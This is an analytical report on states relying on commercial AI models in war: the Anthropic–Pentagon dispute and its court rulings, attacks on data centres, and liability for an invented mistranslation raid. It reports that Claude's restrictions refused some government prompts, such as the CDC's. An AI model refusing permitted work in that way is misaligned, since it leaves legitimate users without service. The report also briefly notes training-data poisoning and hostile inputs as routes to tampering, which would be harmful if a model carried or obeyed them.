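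They also point out that no one can fully trace where a commercial model came from. Defence buyers normally expect a record of every component and everyone who worked on it, so they can rule out tampering. A general-purpose model draws on much of the public internet and on the work of many people who rated or labelled data. An adversary could plant something in that material that a buyer would struggle to find. Hostile inputs can also make a finished model misbehave, and a weakness in one model often exists in others. An army that uses a public model therefore lets its enemies practise attacks on a copy.

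Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. They ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible and more accurate than general-purpose ones.

Supporters of commercial models can reply that much of the evidence against them is out of date, which is true of GPT-3.5's nuclear strikes. The Whisper update also removed most of the invented text that Koenecke and colleagues had confirmed. A small state that built its own model would almost certainly get something weaker than the commercial ones. But greater capability has not removed the problems that matter most for security decisions. The models in the October 2026 planning test were current or nearly so, and the best of them still missed more than a third of what the experts wanted.

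Wide use also exposes faults early. Koenecke and colleagues could test Whisper because anyone could buy access to it, and they published thousands of words of examples that any customer could read. A military transcription tool restricted to two hundred users would not have had this scrutiny, and its makers might have taken years to notice the same problem. The benefit seems to extend to rival products, because once researchers know what to look for, they can test every rival for it.

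However, civilian users mostly find the faults that affect civilians. Doctors and journalists will not discover how a model handles static on a field radio or the slang of a particular militia. They also will not find a weakness that someone planted and intends to keep hidden until a war. The argument about traceability still holds here, and it is strongest for targeting and other work that an enemy would most want to corrupt.

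Few states can afford to train a large model from scratch, so a "military" model will usually be a commercial or open-weight one that an integrator has adapted. For most states, this makes the choice between military and general-purpose models less clear. Running an open-weight model on an isolated network keeps the data on site and keeps the version from changing, which addresses two of the concerns. It doesn't show where the training data came from, and the adapted model still needs testing on the unit's own work.

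The remaining objection is that critics compare models with an ideal analyst, when the real alternative is a tired one at the end of a night shift, or nobody at all. This is fair, because human analysts also mishear calls, skip reports and drop caveats, and the analyst in the invented example had sixty reports to read. Of the experiments here, only Lamparth's compared models with experts on the same military task, and that task was a game with no right answers.

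A ministry could make the comparison itself with 300 old reports whose outcomes it knows. One group of analysts would summarise them unaided late in a shift, a second group would use the assistant, also late in a shift, and the assistant would summarise them alone. If the second group missed fewer warnings than the first, the ministry would have a good reason to use the assistant for that task, whoever built the model.

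## Venezuela and Iran in 2026: a commercial model in operations and commercial data centres under attack

Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude for operations, testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had declared the company a security risk after a dispute over contract terms.

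The United States has a large defence AI programme, so its use of Claude in military operations is weak evidence of how an army without such a programme would fare. The dispute is more useful to other states because it tested how far a provider, an integrator and the provider's home government can each control access to a model.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude reached defence users through an integrator. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Palantir announced that November that it would offer the model on classified networks. No other leading AI company had yet put its models on those networks. Since March 2025, Anthropic has also supplied Claude Gov, a set of models it prepares for national security users, through partners' platforms.

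One of Palantir's products on those networks is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google left in 2018, and puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An officer picks one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

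In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The exercises began before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks, so much of Maven's speed does not come from a chatbot.

Maven accesses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, officers can use the platform to ask questions about documents they upload, build assistants that draw on their organisation's data, and search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of image detections.

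Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that makes Maven easier to operate and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Both could be right. When an officer asks for every missile battery near the coast, Claude may only pass the request to another module, which produces the list. But if Claude reads the intelligence reports and works out which battery matters most, it has made a recommendation. Neither article has enough detail to tell which happens.

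Anthropic sees the least of this work, and its limits on military use exist only in the contract. After it hands over the model, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

Palantir's software passes questions and answers between the user and the model, though CSIS does not say how much of this exchange Palantir's staff may read. The Pentagon has the data and the results but can't fully inspect the products. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that companies' secrecy about their algorithms makes it hard for the military to check for hidden biases that could lead it to mistake civilians for targets.

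### What is known about Caracas and Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. News reports said planners had used Claude. The official evidence is narrower. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a 2 March memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later specified that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier.

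The Pentagon has confirmed that it used Claude in an operation. The appeals court that later ruled on the dispute said the operation took place abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the opinion. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record link the operation to Caracas and identify Palantir as the supplier. None of these accounts describes what Claude did. It may have summarised documents or done something much closer to the assault.

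When Anthropic can't observe how a customer uses its model, it has to ask somebody who can, which makes the executive's question easier to understand. Anthropic suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei, its chief executive, had told the Pentagon he didn't object to that use. Michael still counted the question among his reasons for distrust.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days. Those numbers do not measure how long anyone spent on each target. Intelligence staff build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war, so officers may have examined many of those hit months earlier.

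| Statement | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon used Claude in connection with military operations from 2024 | The appeals court, in an April 2026 order |
| The Pentagon used Claude in an operation that an Anthropic executive asked about | Michael, in a memo and a court declaration |
| That operation was the Caracas raid | Media reports in the court record |
| Maven helped identify targets and choose weapons in Iran | Senior American officials, cited by Klare |
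| Palantir's products were integrated with Claude in March 2026 | Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive |
| Claude helped with target analysis in Iran | News reports |
| Language models made targeting five times faster | One anonymous official, in a book on Project Maven |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" sifted data in seconds. He did not name Claude in the remarks that Klare quotes. The public case that Claude was used to work on Iranian targets therefore rests on journalists' sources and on the fact that it was the language model inside Maven at the time.

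On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed its conversion years earlier. It is unclear whether AI put the school on the target list, and American officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Defense One argues that Maven let the military select targets faster than people could verify them. The outdated record would have misled slower planners too, but they might have had time to check a recent photograph.

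In 2024, Maven's image recognition reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center. A better language model would not improve that accuracy.

### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were already much looser than its public policy. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons identify and attack targets without human input.

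In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance, and Amodei explained why in emails to Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would remain until the law changed.

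On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He set Anthropic a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February.

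Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The strikes on Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in Maven. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

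OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the break and accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The agreement's limit on autonomous weapons depends on law and policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it by changing its own policy, whereas loosening Anthropic's limit would have required Anthropic's consent.

On 2 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for AI on its classified networks. Neither CSIS nor Gupta describes Google's terms. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so Google presumably accepted "any lawful use" as well.

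### A private veto or an honest contract term?

The Pentagon argues first that officials accountable to voters should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, said a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

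Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because no commander would want to wait for a company's answer during an attack.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. The limits had been in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon had granted it a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Miller and Swift (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court it had no access to Claude after deployment and no "kill switch". Anthropic saw the designation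 as punishment for its public views on AI safety.

In Lin's court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so, but the lawsuits were about the penalties the Pentagon had added.

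### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Older law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a refused contract term |
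| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Judge Lin relied heavily on the fact that government officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it hostile, and later discussed using its new Mythos model in sensitive work. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

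In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to reach a deployed model but pointed out that the company shapes each new version and that the military can't use old versions forever. Anyone else who relies on a commercial model will also eventually need new versions shaped by its developer.

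The majority also noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A small foreign ministry with the same subscription would probably have had to put up with the refusals.

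Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law's definition lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, she concluded that the word must also mean something deceptive and intentionally subversive. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

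Her warning seems justified. On the majority's reading, the guardrails OpenAI has promised under its own Pentagon agreement, which would block prohibited requests, could also count as manipulation. OpenAI's protection would then depend largely on the secretary's goodwill. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, though CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

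The majority's best answer concerns who should bear the uncertainty about whether AI models will shut down during important operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in such operations, and judges are badly placed to say how likely that is.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases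 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's order still protects Anthropic's dealings with other agencies and contractors' unrelated business with the company.

### Attacks on data centres and a halt to satellite images

The war also affected services used by states that own none of this technology and had no part in the lawsuits. Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The data centres served customers with very different political allegiances.

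Gupta does not say which services failed or for how long. Losses would differ greatly between customers of the same data centre. A customer with a working copy in another country might be offline for minutes, while one without a copy might lose its files. A ministry with a cloud contract can usually choose where its data sits and pay for a second site. Staff who use a chat assistant on ordinary subscriptions have neither option, and they may not know which country the answers come from.

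Moving government data abroad worked for Ukraine because the data centres were far from the fighting. A Gulf state that chose a nearby data centre, perhaps for speed or to keep its data in the country, left that data within range of Iran's drones.

In March 2026 Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Oracle. It argued that they made an effective contribution to military action against it. At least four of the 18 were among the seven companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced that May. The list also affects neutral countries, because a ministry that keeps its email with Microsoft or Google may depend on a data centre that Iran considers a legitimate target.

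Gupta proposes that providers put military work in separate buildings run by separate legal entities. This would reduce the danger to hospitals and banks, and it seems sensible for a customer as large as the Pentagon. A small army could hardly fill its own data centre, so it would have to share one with either a larger military or civilian customers.

Planet Labs, which sells satellite photographs to governments and businesses, announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. It would make exceptions case by case, such as for urgent and "mission-critical" needs or when it judged release to be in the public interest.

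This would probably affect a neighbouring state without satellites most. It might want to know whether a strike had damaged a chemical plant upwind or whether refugees were gathering near a crossing, and it would have to ask an American company for permission to view the images. It could try suppliers in other countries, though they also answer to governments. An AI assistant that summarises open sources couldn't fill the gap, because it would have lost one of its best sources.

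The White House had a defensible reason if recent pictures would have helped Iran aim at American troops, but such a broad halt also affected customers with no connection to either side. Planet Labs acted on a request, without waiting for a court order, so foreign customers had no ruling to appeal against.

### Does a foreign customer have less protection?

Gupta notes that in its dispute Anthropic had legal recourse, an American court and, early on, an injunction, whereas "a non-US military client has none of that."

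A foreign ministry's position is closer to the Pentagon's than to Anthropic's, because the ministry is a customer that wants a service to continue, while Anthropic was a supplier defending its sales and reputation. The Pentagon's protection was mostly practical. Without needing to win in court, it had copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, six months to replace them, several rival companies ready to supply alternatives, and a president who threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

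A ministry with an ordinary subscription has nothing comparable except the rival companies. The provider hosts the model and can close the account in minutes. The ministry also has weaker legal recourse, though it has some. Lin observed that the older law omits the usual procedural safeguards, presumably because most hostile adversaries are "foreign actors who lack due process rights". But American courts do hear cases brought by foreign companies. The Chinese drone maker DJI challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and in August 2026 an appeals court opinion by Garcia (2026) reversed part of a ruling against it.

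DJI, however, was contesting a label that the Pentagon had put on DJI itself. If Washington told a provider to stop serving a country's army, the order would be directed at the provider, and the army might have no standing to challenge it. The army could sue the provider for breach of contract, but only if the contract promised continued service. Israel reportedly has such a promise from Google and Amazon, but subscribers on standard terms do not.

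A court would probably rule too late to help even a customer with a strong legal claim. Anthropic, which had excellent lawyers, sued on 9 March and did not get its first final ruling until late August. By early April, the United States had struck 13,000 targets in Iran. Gupta's conclusion therefore holds for nearly all foreign customers in wartime, including some who would eventually win their cases.

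A small ministry can switch AI suppliers more easily than the Pentagon could. Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. A ministry analyst who uses a chat assistant in a browser can open a rival's website. Switching to another American company protects her against one company's decision, but not against a US government decision that binds all American companies. Switching to a Chinese service would put her under another government's influence, since China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the security services.

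The dispute may also have affected allies who took no part in it. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users. If their versions run on Claude, and Palantir replaces it to satisfy the Pentagon, those allies will need to test the product again.

Gupta worries most about a "soft kill switch", in which a provider's government has the service slowed or quietly made less accurate while everyone denies it. She gives no example of a government doing this. The 200-millisecond delay she describes could matter in a targeting system but would make no difference to an analyst waiting for a summary. Quietly substituting a weaker model would be more harmful. A ministry could detect that by running the same hundred old reports through the assistant each month and comparing the scores. This test would also catch innocent changes.

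### What a locally run model would change

The most useful part of the Pentagon's position was having a version of the model that its maker could not access. A ministry could get the same advantage by running a model on its own machines. Governments' two main options are to download an open-weight model or to pay for a national model and run it domestically.

| What goes wrong | Foreign cloud service | Downloaded model on the ministry's machines | National model in a domestic data centre |
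|---|---|---|---|
| The provider closes the account | Service stops | No effect | No effect |
| A foreign government orders a cut-off | Service stops | The current version keeps working | The model keeps working; new chips may not arrive |
| A foreign government demands stored data | The provider may have to comply | No provider holds the data | Depends on who runs the data centre |
| A drone hits the building | Service stops unless another site takes over | Same | Same |
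| The model makes a serious error | The provider may fix it | The ministry has to fix it | The national developer may fix it |

Gupta is sceptical of national models because they still need foreign hardware. India has installed more than 38,000 AI processors under its national programme, all of them foreign, and 90% of its AI computing runs on American servers. South Korea has committed $75 billion to national AI, but its model runs on Nvidia chips.

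These figures are good evidence that such countries can't expand without foreign consent, but weaker evidence that anyone could stop what is already running. A chip in a ministry's basement keeps working after the seller's government withdraws its consent, whereas a cloud account may not. The shortage would come later, when the chips failed or a better model needed more of them. That delay may be enough to protect an army that wants to summarise reports through a six-month crisis.

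Gupta also compares foreign AI to the French Rafale fighter. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. A downloaded model is much less restrictive because the ministry's engineers can retrain it on their own documents without anyone's permission, although the ministry may not know what data went into it.

The CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to produce data they hold anywhere in the world, so keeping data within a country's borders offers little protection if an American company runs the data centre. A downloaded model on an isolated network avoids this problem because no foreign company holds the prompts.

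Running a model on a local machine doesn't protect it from bombing, so a country expecting an attack might reasonably use an AI service hosted abroad, much as Ukraine moved its data abroad. A model's files fit on a portable drive, so a ministry could use a better foreign service in peacetime and also keep copies of a downloaded model in several places, each with a machine able to run it. Analysts would need to do real work on the spare model for a few days every few months, to learn which tasks it can't do and to check that staff still know how to start it.

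## Who answers when a commercial tool contributes to harm

A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has nobody else to blame when the model makes a mistake. If it uses an assistant in an office suite, two companies may be involved in producing each answer, but the ministry may have no better claim against either. The people harmed need to know whether anyone has to explain what happened and pay for the harm. The law is fairly clear about this for states and soldiers, but much less clear for companies.

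### An invented raid

Suppose the ministry in the first section's example, which has an office suite but no defence AI programme, is now fighting a border war with a neighbour. Both states have joined Additional Protocol I, which contains most of the treaty rules on attacks in wars between states. The company that sells the suite is the integrator, because the suite's assistant runs on another company's model.

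At two in the morning a radio operator writes down an intercepted message. The analyst on duty doesn't know the language, so she pastes the text into a commercial AI assistant. One verb means "stayed" in the standard language but "left" in the speaker's dialect, and the assistant translates "We left the miller's house" as "We stayed at the miller's house". The analyst reports an enemy team at the house and doesn't mention the assistant. At five a patrol commander orders an attack on the house, and his soldiers kill a couple and their son.

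A sergeant at the next base speaks the dialect and was awake all night. The patrol also had a small camera drone, which nobody used.

| | Knew | Tested | Recorded | Owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | That a machine had translated the message | Nothing | A chat in her own account | A warning that nobody had checked the translation |
| Commander | Only what the report stated | Nothing; sent no drone | The order and its time | Every feasible check on the target |
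| State | That its staff had the assistant | Nothing in this language | The licence | Lawful conduct by its forces, an investigation, compensation for violations |
| Integrator | That a ministry had bought the suite | The suite's general functions | Usage data, perhaps the chat | What the contract promises; checks on human rights risks |
| Provider | That requests came from the integrator | General translation quality | Little that identifies the user | What it promised the integrator; checks on human rights risks |

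The records, including the original chat, may not last. If the provider has updated the model since the raid, an investigator who pastes the message in again may get the correct translation. Without the original chat, it would look as though the analyst had misread a correct translation.

### Precautions before the attack

Under Article 57 of the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Article 52 adds that, in case of doubt, a house must be presumed not to be in military use.

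The commander had three hours, a telephone and a drone, so he could have checked. He had a written report from his own intelligence branch, and officers routinely rely on such reports. But this one rested on a single message about a family home, and a careful officer would have looked at the house first, whoever had translated the message. He therefore probably breached the duty, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The answer could well be different if his soldiers had been under fire with minutes to decide.

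The harder legal question is how far anyone may rely on a machine when making these judgements. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a SIPRI study, finds broad agreement that the law allows some reliance but limits it, because people must keep control over targeting decisions, and less agreement on where the limits are. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that proponents of military AI argue it can make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other experts warn that decision support may weaken the judgement the law requires, because users can end up passively approving what the system suggests.

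The patrol commander didn't know the assistant was involved, so he did not passively approve its output. Only the analyst could have told him, but Article 57 is addressed to people who plan or decide on attacks, and it is debatable whether her report counts as planning. She could have typed "machine translation, unchecked" in five seconds. That would have given the commander a reason for doubt, which would have triggered the presumption that the house was civilian.

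### The state's liability and the commander's

Article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Under the general law of state responsibility, the state is responsible even when soldiers disobey instructions. The ministry can't avoid responsibility by citing a staff rule against using the assistant or by blaming its supplier.

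The state could still argue that there was no violation. Some international lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not breach the rules on attacks. Others think the state is responsible for an attack on civilians whatever its soldiers believed, and that those beliefs matter only to the soldiers' personal guilt. The first view would help a state whose forces had checked carefully and been deceived, but it would give little help to a state whose patrol had a drone and did not use it to check.

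States sometimes pay compensation without accepting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed on those terms to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The miller's relatives might get a similar payment if their government pressed for one. They would find it harder to sue by themselves, because claims under Article 91 are traditionally brought by one state against another, and many national courts have refused to hear them from individuals.

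In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained what information made the farmhouse a military target. The hypothetical ministry would have the same problem if the analyst's chat had disappeared.

Criminal liability is much less likely. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, but the patrol commander believed he was attacking soldiers. Some tribunals have also convicted for recklessness, but relying on one bad report probably isn't reckless.

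Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. A military commander is liable under the court's statute if he knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the raid was a mistake and no subordinates committed a crime, this rule does not make their superiors liable. The assistant's involvement doesn't change that, because it is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

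If the head of intelligence learns why the patrol attacked the miller's house but still lets analysts use unchecked translations for targeting, and a second family dies, a prosecutor could then argue recklessness. The prosecutor would need to prove what the head of intelligence had learned and when. For the first raid, the more likely sanction is a charge of neglecting duty under the country's own military law.

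Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands" problem, in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people at different stages. They discuss it mainly for autonomous weapons but see similar difficulties with decision support. In the invented raid, each person made a modest error, and a prosecutor who considered each error separately might find none serious enough to charge.

### Is an office assistant a means of warfare?

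The protocol doesn't define the weapons, means and methods of warfare that states must review under Article 36. A translation tool isn't a weapon, but it might be a means of warfare, which lawyers commonly define as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, applies this definition to decision support. On this reading, software that maps terrain does not need review, but Israel's Lavender and Gospel do because they help people identify targets, even though officers make the final decision. An assistant that translates intercepts for a target list would seem to need review too, though it would not need it while drafting leave requests.

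According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC reaches a similar result for a different reason. It argues that decision support which influences how forces use their weapons is a method of warfare. A post on an ICRC blog (2022) goes further and proposes that states review "technologies of warfare", since a tool that isn't a weapon may affect an army's capabilities as much as a weapon does. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. It would count software as part of a weapon system only if the software were integral to the weapon, which an office assistant plainly isn't.

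Buchan's reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a review limited to the weapon would cover the patrol's grenades but not how the patrol chose the house. But this reading is awkward to apply to a general-purpose product. The ministry acquired a word processor, and if it "adopted" a targeting tool, it did so with no lawyer present, when an analyst pasted in her first intercept.

Buchan would require a further review after a material change, and quotes a 2016 British government statement that requires one after any change in a system's "use or capability". Under that wording, the first intercept should have triggered a review. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, but Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review. If a product may change every few weeks, a small legal office could only sustain reviews after material changes.

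More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons at all. Some may do so in secret, so the real number could be higher. The United States and Israel have not joined but do carry out reviews, though the United States says it does so as a matter of policy and does not accept the article as customary law binding all states. Ministries that have never reviewed a weapon are unlikely to start by reviewing commercial software such as email.

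Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee. Buchan accepts that one official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser, could do the review, but doubts that people in the field would have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. They would also need test results, and the invented ministry has none.

A reviewer would not have banned the assistant, because translating a message is lawful, but could usefully have set a condition, for example that nobody may attack on the basis of a machine translation until a speaker of the language has checked the original. That condition would probably have saved the miller's family. The ministry could have adopted it in a one-line order, without deciding whether an assistant is a means of warfare.

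### When a shared data centre becomes a lawful target

Under Article 52, a building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that runs an army's battlefield map can meet both conditions even if it also holds a hospital's records.

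The treaty has no intermediate category for buildings that civilians and soldiers share. On the usual view, military use of one hall can make the whole building a military objective, at least if an attacker can't hit that hall separately. The attacker must still consider the hospital, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

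Lawyers disagree about what belongs in that comparison. The ICRC would include foreseeable knock-on effects, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its records, while others would count less of the indirect harm. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object" that the law protects. If it isn't, an attacker could ignore the loss of a country's land registry as long as the building was empty, even though data is most of what makes a data centre valuable to civilians.

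The requirement of a definite military advantage helps protect ordinary cloud services, because destroying one building gains an attacker very little if traffic moves to another site within minutes. Destroying a hall with the only copy of a military system would gain far more. The analyst's translation would hardly make her supplier's data centre a lawful target, since the data centre contributed very little and another site could have done the same work.

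Iran's 2026 list of 18 technology companies doesn't fit this test, because the law classifies particular objects and people, not whole companies. Microsoft's sales office in a neighbouring capital does not become a lawful target just because a Microsoft data centre elsewhere serves an army. Microsoft's staff are civilians, and they lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

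When the data centre is in a country outside the war, the attacker also needs a lawful basis for using force there. A 1907 Hague convention lets neutral states leave telegraph and telephone lines open to the warring sides if they treat both alike. A Gulf government could argue that the same rule should apply to cloud services. The comparison is reasonable for carrying messages but weaker for storing and analysing an army's target data.

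### What AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the Act's introductory text, covers systems that aren't sold exclusively for those purposes, such as an AI office assistant. A company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but if a ministry uses a system sold for civilian purposes in defence, that use is outside the Act.

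In the case of the raid, nobody would have to assess the risks of translating intercepts with the underlying model, even if the ministry were in the EU. The model's provider would have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. The information on the model's limits would go to the integrator, which has no legal duty under the Act to pass it on to an intelligence branch.

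The EU excluded military uses from the AI Act because its treaties leave national security to member states and because, according to recital 24, international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion works tolerably well for systems that armies order and test themselves. But it assumes that a military process takes over where civilian law stops, and a state without a defence AI programme has no such process.

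Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters relating to national defence. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. The convention would normally cover a police force's use of a commercial assistant to translate a burglar's phone call, but it would not cover the army's use of the same assistant.

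Product liability law may reach further. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and, unlike the AI Act, has no exclusion for military use. But courts generally apply the law of the place where the damage happened, so the directive would seldom apply to harm outside the EU.

### What the companies owe

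Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for the harm their business may do to people, act to prevent it and report on what they have done. In armed conflict, they should also respect the laws of war. The principles are not binding, and a company's responsibility under them depends on its connection to the harm. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should help repair it. If the company did neither, but the harm is directly linked to its product through a customer, it should use whatever influence it has over that customer.

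In the invented raid, the integrator and the provider could both plausibly claim the weaker connection, because they sold an ordinary product and did not know about the intercept. That claim would be less convincing if the integrator's sales staff had shown the intelligence branch how to translate documents, or if the provider had switched off safeguards at the ministry's request. Unit 8200's work with Microsoft engineers was closer to cases like these.

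A usage policy that bans intelligence work also lets the provider argue that the customer broke the rules. That argument is strong in a contract dispute but weaker under the Guiding Principles, where a company is expected to check whether its measures work. A provider that sells to defence ministries and never asks how they use the product has done little to check this.

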